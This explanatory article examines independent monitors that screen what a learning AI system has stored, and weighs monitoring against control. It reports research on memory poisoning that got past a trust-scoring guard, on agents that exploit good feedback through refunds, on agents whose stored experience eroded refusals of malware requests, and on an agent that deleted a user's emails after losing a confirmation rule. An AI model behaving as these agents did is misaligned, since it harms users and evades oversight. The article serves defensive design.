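# Independent monitors of a learning system's knowledge

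## The proposal and the parts it consists of

An independent monitor of a learning system's knowledge is a second computer system that reads what the learning system has learned since its release, judges whether any of it could lead to harm, and blocks, removes or restricts whatever it judges harmful. A "learning system" here is one that keeps acquiring knowledge while people use it, such as a household robot that picks up a new chore from its owner, or an office assistant that works out from a few months of correspondence who approves which invoices. Its designers never reviewed that knowledge because it did not exist when they finished their work. The system keeps what it has learned in its knowledge store, and each separable piece of the store, such as a note, a rule or a skill, is called an item.

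### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers ordinarily test a system, fix what they find and release it. Their results say something about later behaviour only as long as the thing they tested stays the same. Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, recall the usual assumption in artificial intelligence that an agent's behaviour depends on its architecture (the fixed machinery), its store of knowledge and the environment it acts in. In symbols:

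behaviour = f(A, K, E)

where A is the architecture, K the knowledge store and E the environment. Tests before release sample this function at K₀, the store as it stood on release day. Some months later the system runs on a different store, Kₜ. The tests may still be a good guide to A, which has not changed. They give no information about what entered K in the meantime.

Developers can and should test likely lessons in advance, but they can't test them all, because such a system is meant to take on tasks that nobody listed beforehand. Wray and colleagues note that the task requirements of a general system of this kind are by definition unknown in advance. New items also interact with old ones. In *Learning Task Knowledge*, Salvucci, Laird and colleagues describe interference, in which learning one task makes an agent worse at another it had already mastered. Thirty lessons, each of which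 a system may or may not have received, allow about a billion (2³⁰) different stores of knowledge.

A better reply is to test the system again after every lesson. Shah, Gluck and colleagues, in *Task Instruction*, liken teaching machines to agile programming, in which programmers add one small function at a time and check it and all the old ones each time. A learning system could be tested the same way, but somebody would have to run the tests in a kitchen or on a road while the owner waits, and tests written before a lesson may not cover what the lesson changed. Testing matters even more when machines are connected, because a bad lesson could spread from one to the others. Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, points out that robots able to share knowledge could learn in parallel, so that a person who teaches one of them teaches all of them.

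### The proposal

The proposal is for a monitor, separate from the learning system, that has access to and control over the system's knowledge store and uses that access and control to screen for harm.

Access is what the monitor can read. That might be the whole store or only new items, with or without their provenance, which is the record of where each item came from and what the system derived it from. Screening is judging whether an item, stored or incoming, could cause harm. Control is what the monitor can do after judging an item. It can refuse the item entry, quarantine it until someone has looked at it, restrict when the learning system may use it, delete it, or roll the entire store back to an earlier state.

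A monitor is independent to the degree that its failures are unrelated to the learning system's failures. Making the monitor a separate program on the same computer helps little if both go wrong in the same cases.

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that observes older cars breaking the speed limit and learns to do the same. Suppose an engineer fits the car with a device that compares its speed with the posted limit and cuts the throttle if the car exceeds it. The device catches speeding from any cause, including a faulty sensor, and doesn't need information about what the car has learned, but it acts only once the car is going too fast. The proposed monitor would instead check the car's knowledge store for the learned habit, perhaps overnight, before the car had acted on it. For speeding, the throttle device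 is probably the better choice, since speed is easy to measure and a second's excess rarely does damage. Monitoring the knowledge store is more useful when the first harmful act could do serious damage, or when a learned item goes unused until a rare situation triggers its use.

An agent can also monitor itself. Salvucci and colleagues list this among the abilities that a teachable agent should have. The agent notices when a new lesson conflicts with something it learned earlier, perhaps from another teacher, and either works out the best resolution or asks. This is useful and takes fewer resources than a second system, but the agent judges the new lesson against a store that may already contain the error. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), a design for software agents in communication networks, includes a similarly limited check, which keeps the agent's knowledge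 logically consistent as new knowledge comes in. If everything a car has stored favours speeding, its knowledge is consistent but harmful, and a consistency check might reject the one correct lesson. In the same design, the knowledge repository also holds the agent's value system, the scales and rules by which it estimates the costs and benefits of its actions. If learning can change those rules, it can also change the standard by which the agent judges what it learns.

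Finally, an off switch stops everything. Scheutz discusses this switch, nicknamed the "Big Red Button", as the last resort for a machine that has developed in a dangerous direction. Pressing it requires no knowledge of the store. But the owner of the speeding car loses the use of the car, and the car still has its speeding habit when someone switches it on again.

Much of the discussion of these arrangements conflates oversight with control. Oversight means finding out what a system has learned or done and telling someone, while control means being able to change it. A monitor that has only access can report a dangerous item, but someone else must act on the report. A monitor that also has control can act within a second of the item's arrival, but can do damage just as quickly if its judgement is wrong. Etzioni and Etzioni lean towards oversight. Their systems would correct a machine that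 strays, but they reject "strong" controls because operational systems need latitude to act on what they learn from experience. The proposal under examination here goes further by letting the monitor change the store itself.

### Where the knowledge sits

What a monitor can read depends on how the learning system stores its knowledge, and one system may store it in several forms at once.

Facts and rules are the easiest to read. If a kitchen robot's owner has told it that cereal belongs in the pantry, the robot holds a fact. If it puts cereal away whenever it finds a box on the table, it holds a rule. In *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Mohan and colleagues describe a working research example, Rosie, a robotic agent that takes instruction in restricted English. Rosie has learned over forty simple games and puzzles, as well as chores such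 as fetching and storing objects. When an instructor teaches Rosie a task, Rosie writes a definition of the task into its long-term memory for facts. It then interprets that definition to perform the task, and in the process builds rules that it can run directly. According to Salvucci and colleagues, the rules run 80 times faster than the interpreted definition.

One lesson now exists in two forms, so a monitor that deleted the definition might leave the fast rules working. Wray and colleagues describe a similar scattering in Soar, the architecture on which Laird and colleagues built Rosie, and in ACT-R, a comparable architecture. Both spread the representation of a task over separate memories for facts, procedures and past episodes. An item therefore may not be a single entry that a monitor can delete.

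Notes from experience record what happened and sometimes how to interpret it. An assistant that once missed a delivery may write down that the concierge leaves at five. Salvucci and colleagues recommend that an agent keep such records and reason about them later, since it may lack the time or computing power to see the pattern as events happen. A monitor that reads each note on arrival may therefore find nothing wrong with any of them, but the agent may draw a harmful conclusion from twenty harmless notes a week later.

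Skills can take the form of code. For example, someone asks a computer assistant to turn a pile of receipts into an expense report, and the assistant writes a short program, keeps it, and runs it again every month. Shah and colleagues expect teaching by instruction to replace mostly small programs like this, a page or two long. A page of code is short enough to inspect, but unlike a fact about cereal, it has effects that depend on the files and accounts it runs on.

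Network weights are the hardest case. A neural network's weights are a large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and they change as it learns. A phone keyboard that trains a small network on its owner's typing stores its knowledge of the owner's phrases in these weights. That knowledge has no separate entries to open, and perhaps no distinct items at all, because one lesson may alter many weights and each weight may help store many lessons. Wray and colleagues imagine a solar-powered drone that spends years searching the ocean for plastic waste, perceives the world through instruments no human has, and keeps learning by methods that people find difficult to interpret. To teach it anything, a human would first need an interface between the drone's internal representations and human ones. A monitor that had to explain its findings to people would need one too.

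### Where the idea comes from

Etzioni and Etzioni published the clearest early case for a second system. They proposed that AI researchers build "AI Guardians", systems that verify whether operational AI systems have strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring them back if they have. They gave three reasons. First, operational systems keep learning after launch and may stray far from their guidelines, and no human can follow the changes, let alone in real time. Second, the systems are becoming opaque to people, in three ways distinguished by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. An owner may keep an algorithm secret, the public may lack the training to understand it, or its scale may make it incomprehensible even to its programmers. Third, the systems increasingly make choices on their own, sometimes against the original guidelines.

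Continued learning is the strongest of these reasons for a monitor of knowledge, because if people cannot keep up, a machine has to do at least the first reading. Opacity is also a reason to use a machine, but it could also be an obstacle, since a store that people cannot read may be no easier for another machine to read. Etzioni and Etzioni do not explain how a guardian would read it. Growing autonomy concerns what systems do, so it supports monitoring behaviour at least as well as monitoring knowledge.

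Their guardians come in several types. An interrogator would find out why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing. An auditor would examine the treatment advice that software gives in intensive care units, where a doctor may find it legally risky to disagree with the software. An enforcer would warn a military contractor about repeated break-ins to its computers and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. Ethics bots would infer a person's moral preferences from records of their actions and steer their machines accordingly, for example by limiting a financial program to socially responsible companies. The type that matters here is the monitor. They write that a self-driving car, because it learns and changes, needs an AI monitor on board to ensure that its learning does not lead it to break the law.

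Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it watches, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is quite reliable and far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison suits an off switch or the throttle device better than it suits screening, because a breaker trips on one measurable quantity, the current, and no instrument gives a comparable reading for the harm in a sentence or a script. They seem aware of this gap, because the research they call for includes work to formalize laws and values, similar to earlier attempts to formalize "harm", and labelled collections of legal and ethical dilemmas from which a machine could learn. They also ask who will guard the guardians, and leave the final decision to people.

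Three years later, *Interactive Task Learning* (Gluck and Laird, 2019) approached the question from the teacher's side. The volume, edited by Gluck and Laird, presents the results of a Strüngmann Forum, a meeting of researchers from several disciplines, on machines that people teach by instruction and demonstration instead of programming them. It includes the chapters by Scheutz, Laird, Salvucci, Shah, Wray and their colleagues. After describing how a machine can mislearn a task from a well-meaning teacher, Scheutz turns to teachers who mean harm. He asks how a machine would know that a task is off limits if an instructor set out to teach it terrorism, and who should control what a robot may learn and use. He says there are currently no good answers. His distinction between learning and use gives two places to intervene, since a monitor can prevent the machine from learning an item or let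 the machine learn it and limit what it does with it.

Scheutz proposes building safeguards into the machine itself. Teachers could give it ethical principles together with the task, and mechanisms in its architecture should prevent unethical behaviour, since a machine that follows instructions blindly is "a recipe for disaster". Salvucci and colleagues include safety among their criteria for evaluating teachable agents, meaning whether an agent can offer some guarantee of safe operation when a malicious or mischievous instructor teaches it undesirable behaviour. They too want the agent itself to have this capability, by recognizing behaviour that violates a set of norms and telling facts from "alternative facts". A later criterion, risk, covers the danger an agent poses to itself or others while it learns or performs a task, as when a car learning to drive causes an accident. Neither criterion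 mentions a second system. Both are short items in a long list, and according to the preface to *Interactive Task Learning*, the group chapters summarize perspectives and open questions and are not consensus documents.

Two other passages in the volume describe access close to a monitor's, but for different purposes. Salvucci and colleagues consider "radical transparency", a design in which people could follow a summary of the agent's internal state and browse what it knows about the world and its tasks. They doubt that a complex agent can be summarized this way, though they think the idea may suit simpler ones. Shah and colleagues describe the model that a good tutor keeps of a student. The simplest version divides the subject into small components and marks each as mastered or not, or gives it a value between 0 and 1. A "buggy" model also lists the student's incorrect beliefs. A very similar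 record would be useful to a monitor, but the tutor infers it from the student's performance, not from direct inspection, and keeps it in order to teach better. Even for teaching, the evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which human teachers who received information about their students' misconceptions rarely used it.

Each of these authors supplied part of the proposal, but none states the whole, so it would be wrong to name any of them as its originator. Etzioni and Etzioni describe a separate system, the guardian, and worry about learning after release, but they do not specify that the guardian reads or edits a knowledge store. Scheutz asks about control over what a machine learns, but does not include a second system to exercise it.

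In 2019 the question mattered mainly to research laboratories. It has become practical because companies now sell AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user, and many of these agents keep memories between sessions. If a user mentions a preference on Monday, the agent may act on it on Thursday. A coding agent may write itself notes about a project and read them the next day, though nobody at the developer has checked them.

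### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can be wrong in two ways, and both have a rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor passes as harmless. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful. Over the items that the monitor examines:

miss rate = harmful items it passes ÷ all harmful items

false alarm rate = harmless items it flags ÷ all harmless items

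Either figure is of little use without the other, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Most monitors will give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful items will generally flag more harmless ones too.

Harmful items are presumably rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true findings. Suppose a store holds 10,000 items, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It catches 18 of the harmful items but also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of what it flags is harmful. A person could review those flags in an afternoon, but if the monitor deletes items without review, the learning system loses about 100 items it should have kept.

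False alarms can cause harm as well as waste. Etzioni and Etzioni report complaints that automatic emergency brakes, which stop a car without the driver's input, often act for no reason and that the sudden stops endanger other cars. A monitor of knowledge could fail in the same way. The car that has learned that others speed can use this fact to predict what the vehicle behind will do, but its habit of copying them is harmful. If a monitor deleted the fact along with the habit, the car would obey the law but misjudge traffic.

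Salvucci and colleagues suggest testing the agent's own defences with a collection of instructions, examples and demonstrations, some containing valid knowledge and some invalid, and seeing which the agent accepts. The same method would work for a monitor. The miss rate is the share of bad lessons the agent accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of good lessons it rejects. Both rates hold only for the kinds of bad lesson that somebody thought to include in the collection.

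## What makes stored knowledge harmful

Counting a monitor's misses and false alarms requires first deciding which items are harmful. Some items are dangerous in themselves, while others are dangerous only in combination with other items or only in some uses. A system can also learn a harmful tendency to act in a certain way without storing any dangerous statement.

### Harm as damage to the world

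Computer scientists tried to define harm for machines long before companies sold agents with memories. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent whose user asks it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. (Oren Etzioni later co-wrote the proposal for AI Guardians.) To rule such plans out, they give the agent constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement about the world. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and W₁, …, Wₙ the states after each of the agent's n actions. Then:

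a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, wherever C is true in W₀, it is also true in every one of W₁, …, Wₙ

For the files, C is "this file is on the backup tape or still on the disk". Before the agent adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would make C false. If so, it can archive the file first or look for another way to free space, and if neither is possible, it refuses the request. A weaker constraint, restore(C), only requires C to be true again when the plan ends, and the user's order overrides it if the two conflict. Under restore, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, provided it compresses them again afterwards.

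This definition needs no general theory of human welfare, and the constraints can never contradict one another, because each forbids only new violations. But somebody has to write down every C, and the method assumes that the agent knows the complete state of the world and that only the agent changes it. Weld and Etzioni leave open how to do without these assumptions and whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm.

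For a monitor of knowledge there is a further gap, since the constraints apply to actions and a stored item is not an action. One way to bridge it is to ask what difference the item makes. Let harm(K) be the probability that a system running on the store K brings about a forbidden state, or helps someone else to do so. The harm that an item x adds is then:

d(x, K) = harm(K with x) − harm(K without x)

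Nobody can calculate this number for a real household robot, but writing it down shows what must be decided in choosing a criterion for harmful knowledge. The number may depend on x alone, on the rest of K, or on who uses the system and for what purpose.

### Too much, too little and the wrong thing

Learning can go wrong without producing anything a monitor could usefully delete. Scheutz gives the example of an algorithm that should learn to detect faces in pictures. It may learn the wrong thing and detect humans instead. It may learn too little and miss some faces in certain lighting. Or it may learn too much and detect people's sexual orientation as well as their faces.

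Only the extra ability is an obvious target for deletion. A monitor could also flag the detector of humans, but deleting it would not give the designers the face detector they wanted. The system's failure to detect faces in poor light leaves no stored knowledge for a monitor to read.

Scheutz's other example is harder to classify. An instructor teaches a search and rescue robot to find wounded people in collapsed buildings. The robot comes across someone who is unhurt, concludes that it cannot report a person who is not wounded, and injures them so that it can. This robot is better described as having learned too little than as having learned the wrong thing, because it has no rule against injuring people to reach its goal. Scheutz thinks such cases are hard to prevent without explicit constraints of this kind. His robot that builds a fence out of the neighbour's fence also lacks a constraint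 on how it reaches its goal. One could also say the rescue robot learned the wrong goal, since the instructor meant "find people who are trapped". But the stored goal is just what the instructor said, and a monitor could reasonably judge "find wounded people" to be harmless.

A monitor could keep a list of rules that every store must contain and raise an alarm if one is missing. This would catch the gaps that somebody had thought of. It would also give some protection against the monitor itself, which could make the system more dangerous by deleting a protective rule (one for which d is negative). Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report of an agent that lost such a rule without any monitor's involvement. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses it discarded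 the instruction. The agent then began deleting its user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

### Dangerous in itself

An item is dangerous in itself if d(x, K) is large for almost any K. Examples are a program that erases every disk it can reach and a rule that unlocks the front door for anyone who claims to be a courier. A monitor can check for such items one at a time and needs to know little about the rest of the store.

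Scheutz's face detector can detect sexual orientation, but it is doubtful whether this ability is harmful in itself. It does no damage while it stays inside the system, and becomes dangerous once somebody can access the results. Calling it dangerous in itself because a face detector has no good use for it is still a judgement about its likely uses.

An experiment with tools that agents write for themselves gives a rough idea of how many failures this criterion covers. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents built on eight language models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting an archive file to a folder, and the agent could write a tool for it and keep the tool. The second was similar but potentially risky, because the new archive might contain a malicious path, such as one leading to the computer's password file.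 Averaged over the eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. A language model acting as judge found that the stored tool was itself vulnerable in 34.5 per cent of the second tasks, and that in another 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent applied it without the necessary checks. A perfect inspector of tools would therefore have prevented little more than half of the failures. This split is only approximate, because the cases are few, each targets a known type of vulnerability, and the judge may have misattributed some failures.

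Agents can also miss clear danger. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28 per cent of the samples, but 69 per cent when told to assess each project's safety first.

### Two harmless notes

Suppose a household assistant stores two notes:

- The spare key is under the blue flowerpot.
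- The family is away from 3 to 17 August.

The assistant can use the note about the key to help a child who is locked out, and the note about the holiday to pause the grocery deliveries. Anyone who reads both notes knows how to get into the house and when nobody will be there.

Let k be the note about the key, a the note about the absence, and b the burglar's information, which follows from k and a together. Write D(K) for everything that a reader of the store K can work out. Then:

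D({k}) = {k}

D({a}) = {a}

D({k, a}) = {k, a, b}

If b is the only forbidden result, each note is safe alone, but the two together are not. So d(a, K) is zero when K is empty and positive when K contains k.

No screen that checks notes one at a time can judge the stores {k}, {a} and {k, a} all correctly, however well it reads each note. Such a screen passes or flags a note regardless of what else is in the store. It must pass k to judge {k} correctly and pass a to judge {a} correctly, so it also passes both notes in {k, a}, which are harmful together. If it flags k to prevent this, it raises a false alarm in every household where the family is at home.

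Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the underlying theorem for AI agents that combine their capabilities: two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) derives the same result from a single rule, "p₁ and p₂ imply q", in a simple logical language for databases. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and says the result is valuable because it applies to agents. He works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods, which is a reason for some caution about his wider claims, though anyone can check the proof by hand. He also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections involved a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common among software tools, but it doesn't show how often they are harmful.

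The remedy is to judge each new note together with the notes already stored. When the holiday note arrives, the monitor must find the key note and detect that the two together could enable a burglary. It must also check larger sets, because a harmful conclusion may require three notes or ten, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. Once the monitor has found a minimal harmful set, meaning one that becomes harmless if any one item is removed, it needs to act on only one item. Here it might restrict the key note until 17 August and delete nothing.

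Spera's model has two limits as a guide for monitors. It assumes that every subset of a safe set is safe, so deleting an item never does harm. That is false for the rescue robot and for the agent that lost its instruction about confirmation. The model also counts only what is in the combined sets, but a person may already know the missing piece. For example, a burglar who has watched the family load the car needs only the note about the key.

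### The same knowledge, helpful and harmful

Some stored knowledge is dangerous only in some uses, and is usually called dual use. A cleaning robot may store the fact that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed. It needs this fact to keep the bottles apart, but a person could use it to hurt a flatmate. A medical assistant that knows the dose at which a heart drug becomes toxic can catch a prescribing error, but could also tell a poisoner how much to use. Reading the item more closely doesn't show whether it will be used for harm, because both uses depend on the same information.

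The setting can change without anyone intending harm. In another case from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later reused the tool, unchanged, on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient, though it may have been adequate for the customer data.

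Cases like these support an argument that a monitor should not screen knowledge at all. Knowledge does no harm until somebody acts on it, and at that point a monitor can find out more than it could when the item arrived: who is asking, what they have asked before, and what the system is about to do. Checking at the time of use also preserves the good uses, which deletion would prevent along with the bad ones. Weld and Etzioni's agent, for example, may know how to delete files, but it checks each deletion before adding it to the plan.

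Checking a system's knowledge only when it is used can fail because some uses cannot be stopped in time. An agent can delete many emails before its owner reaches the computer. Other harmful acts happen where the monitor cannot see them, as when an assistant tells a caller where the key is and the caller breaks in a week later. The monitor could check what the assistant tells the caller, but if the caller says he is the plumber and the family does have a plumber, the disclosure looks the same as a harmless one while the monitor can still intervene. If the assistant has also copied its notes to other machines, there may be no monitor watching those copies.

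The reply doesn't justify screening all stored knowledge, and Weld and Etzioni's two constraints suggest a rough way to divide the cases. If the damage is the kind that restore covers, which somebody can clean up afterwards, it is probably better to leave the knowledge alone and check how it is used. If the damage is the kind that dont-disturb covers, or if the monitor couldn't see or recognize the use, there is a case for acting on the stored knowledge in advance, even though this would prevent some good uses. The monitor should not decide for itself how much benefit to give up, because that is a question of policy.

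Restricting an item is a compromise between the two positions. The cleaning robot keeps the fact about bleach and may use it to store bottles and to answer questions about safe cleaning. But a monitor that restricts items has to check uses too, because someone's question has to be recognized as one about safe cleaning before the robot may answer it.

### A tendency to act

A customer service agent may learn that customers give high ratings after getting refunds. This observation is true and fairly harmless. It becomes harmful when the agent starts giving refunds to get high ratings, including to customers who aren't entitled to them.

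Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of such an agent's work, saving its experiences and testing it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A monitor that relied on the agent's past conduct would have had no warning. Similarly, Sheth and colleagues argue that when a system keeps producing new things, earlier outputs that were judged safe may not represent the risks of later ones.

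In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had received good feedback over the one that served the user or the business. They never did so without a history. In one medical case, the agent told a person who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Because the researchers designed the histories to induce this mistake, the figure measures how susceptible the models are and is only weak evidence of how often an ordinary history would mislead them.

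The experiment with a coding agent is better evidence on that point, because the agent built up its own history. It worked for three rounds on a standard set of software problems and summarized its successful strategies in memory. The researchers then asked it to write malicious software, using 160 requests from a separate test. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and completed 0.6 per cent. With its notes on ordinary programming, which no attacker had touched, it refused 54.4 per cent and completed 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

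Harmful knowledge can be stored in a network's weights or in a system's procedures as well as in notes. Shao and colleagues tested language models that had been trained on tasks the models generated themselves, which changes the weights, and found that they had become less safe. In the training runs the researchers carried out themselves, the decline was gradual. In another system, an automatic search improved the procedure for answering coding requests. The winning procedure produced three answers and combined them, but the final step tended to select the most detailed one, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

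Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks can make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. They let agents built on seven models collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, left the weights unchanged, and measured the share of harmful requests each agent carried out before and after. The share rose for every model on all three tests. On a web-browsing test, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents behaved worse when they retrieved more of the harmless entries at once. To test whether longer prompts caused the rise, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's share was 38 per cent, close to the original 37.

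Zhao and colleagues conclude that experience of completing tasks makes an agent more inclined to complete the next one, whatever it is. They traced most of the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe to two kinds of stored entry. Some entries described an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in a few, such as lighting something in a house. Others were bland routines such as "open, then place". In a remaining group of cases, the experience had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly, so it could finish tasks it had previously failed. This group made up 38.9 per cent of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the measured decline in safety is therefore better described as the agent becoming more competent than as it becoming less cautious, although an agent that avoids harm only through formatting errors was not safe to begin with. Both studies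 used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may be less affected.

The burglar's information disappears if the monitor removes either household note, but a tendency of this kind, built up over hundreds of routine entries, may survive the loss of any one of them. This is because d(x, K) is close to zero for each entry, even though harm(K) is far higher than it was for the empty store. An inspector reading "open, then place" has no reason to flag it. A monitor can instead run the learning system on a fixed set of dangerous requests, with and without its store, and compare the refusals, as both studies did. This test doesn't show which entries are responsible, and it detects only tendencies that the chosen requests bring out.

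Deletion may not be the best remedy either. Zhao and colleagues also gave an agent 50 harmful tasks mixed in with the harmless ones. When its memory included examples of refusing those tasks, the share of harmful requests it carried out rose much less, but it also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

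## Screening knowledge kept as separate records

Many AI agents built on language models store what they learn as short pieces of text in a separate memory, while the model itself does not change after release. These texts include facts about the user, summaries of conversations and procedures that worked. When a request comes in, the agent's software searches this memory and adds a few relevant texts to the model's input. A monitor can read the stored texts one by one, which makes knowledge kept this way the easiest to screen.

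Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a stored item into phases. Four of these give a monitor an opportunity to act: when the agent writes the item, while the item lies in the store, when the agent retrieves it, and just before it influences an action. (The survey's lead authors work for MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems for agents, and they cite several of their own.)

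### One note at four points

Suppose an office assistant pays a firm's invoices. An email arrives, and the assistant stores this note:

- Harlow Plumbing has changed banks. Its new account number ends in 4471.

The wording is the same whether the plumbers or a fraudster sent the email. If the plumbers sent it, the note is true and the assistant needs it, but if a fraudster did, the next payment will go to the fraudster.

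The monitor can first screen a note when the assistant writes it. Refusing the note then prevents all its effects, because the assistant has not yet used it or drawn conclusions from it. This is also the only time the monitor can directly observe whether the information came from an email, the user's keyboard or the accounting software. Later it has to rely on a record. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes keeping such a record with every stored object, giving its source, the time, whether anyone has verified it, and links to earlier versions. A monitor that reads an item as it comes in can catch a script that erases disks, but it can't tell whether the account number is genuine or foresee harm that depends on a note the assistant will store next month.

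Lin and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement, VerificAgent, in which a person checks candidate memories before the system freezes them. This suits an agent that learns its job once, but someone would have to check new memories every day if the agent kept learning daily.

The monitor has more time while the note is in the store. It can compare the note with all the others overnight, find the old account number and flag the conflict, or find pairs such as the house key and the holiday dates. It can also check how the agent has changed the note. Agents merge and shorten their memories, and "according to an email, Harlow has changed banks" may become "Harlow has changed banks". Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in another. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had,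 and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

*Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) proposes a scheduled audit of the entries on which many others depend. The software temporarily suspends an entry, repeats the queries that used it, and measures whether the answers get worse. If they get better, it archives the entry. Miteski's aim is to stop old errors from becoming entrenched, but a monitor could use the same test to look for harm. He presents no results. An overnight check would also be too late if the assistant had already acted on the entry that afternoon, for example by paying an invoice.

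On Thursday an invoice from Harlow Plumbing arrives and the assistant searches its memory. The monitor can now see the request and the few notes the model will receive with it. This leaves far fewer combinations to check for harm, since ten notes form only about a thousand (2¹⁰). The monitor can also check whether the person asking is allowed to see the notes and whether the notes still apply. Lin and colleagues give the example of a former company policy, which is relevant to an audit of past decisions but should not guide a decision today.

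According to Lin and colleagues, retrieval has received more work on defences than any other stage. One retrieval defence, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning that follows from related memories and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. The false account number would stand out against three older notes with a different number, but so would the new number after any real change of bank. Lin and colleagues also cite a test in which plain false statements got past the content screens. Ranking outside sources lower improved accuracy, but could also exclude true information from them.

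The monitor has the most definite information just before the payment, when it can see the sum, the payee and the account number. It can compare the number with the supplier register or ask a person, and the wording of the note no longer matters. But it can't stop a payment that the bookkeeper makes herself after asking the assistant for the account number. The agent may also skip a check because it remembers that somebody has already made it. Lin and colleagues describe a design for such cases in which the agent must consult a receipt from the software that carried out the check, since its memory may be false.

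The monitor can best assess an item's origin when the item is written, and its consequences just before an action. When the item is written, the monitor should therefore record information it can use later to judge the action, such as a trust score or a label of origin.

### A score for trust

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a trust-scoring monitor for an agent that writes short programs to answer clinicians' questions from hospital records. Each item in the agent's memory consists of a question, the knowledge the agent retrieved for it, and the program it wrote.

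Each item gets a score between 0 and 1. A language model acting as a guard first assesses whether the program is safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer agrees with the correct one. The monitor then adjusts the score. It compares the answer with the data set's correct answers, can run the program again in an isolated environment, and searches for dangerous commands and phrases typical of known attacks. It stores the item only if the final score is high enough and the item has failed no critical check. Sunil and colleagues call scores of 0.8 and above high, scores from 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and lower scores low.

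The software uses the trust score again at retrieval, lowering it more the older the item is. Items whose reduced score is below a threshold, 0.5 in the tests, don't reach the model. The software ranks the rest by a combination of trust and similarity to the request. Sunil and colleagues don't give the rate of decay. If scores halved every year, an item stored at 0.8 would fall below 0.5 after about eight months.

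The test of the monitor used 101 requests designed to plant false records. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor checked 23 items, scored them between 0 and 0.4, and rejected them all, so nothing harmful or useful entered the memory. In a run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, it checked 151 items and accepted 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. The attack had produced 54 of those 82. Even if all 69 rejected items were harmful, the monitor missed about 44 per cent of the harmful items, and if some of the rejected items were harmless, it missed a higher share.

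A better threshold would not have helped, because the rejected items in the Gemini run scored at most 0.4 and the accepted ones scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values gives the same result. The score measured the guard's confidence, which was also high for well-phrased false records. The same model ran the agent and served as the guard, which probably made matters worse. Both models are old, and a newer guard may judge better, but outside a test it would not have the list of correct answers that this guard could compare against.

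In applying decay, Sunil and colleagues assume that old information is more likely to be obsolete or corrupted, which is reasonable for a bank account but not for an allergy. In their experiments, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62 per cent of the time when its memory was empty, but less than 7 per cent of the time when the memory already held six ordinary entries, two of them about the patient concerned. This suggests that correct old entries protect an agent by reducing the influence of bad ones, so a rule that removes entries because they are old could eliminate this protection.

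### Authority fixed by origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a monitor that determines what an item may do based on where it came from, without judging its content.

The monitor labels each item by the channel it came through when the agent writes it. Items from the user or a trusted tool may lead to consequential actions, such as making payments, changing settings or sending data. The agent's own notes may inform its answers. The agent is not allowed to act on items from untrusted outside sources, but it may mention them in an answer along with their source.

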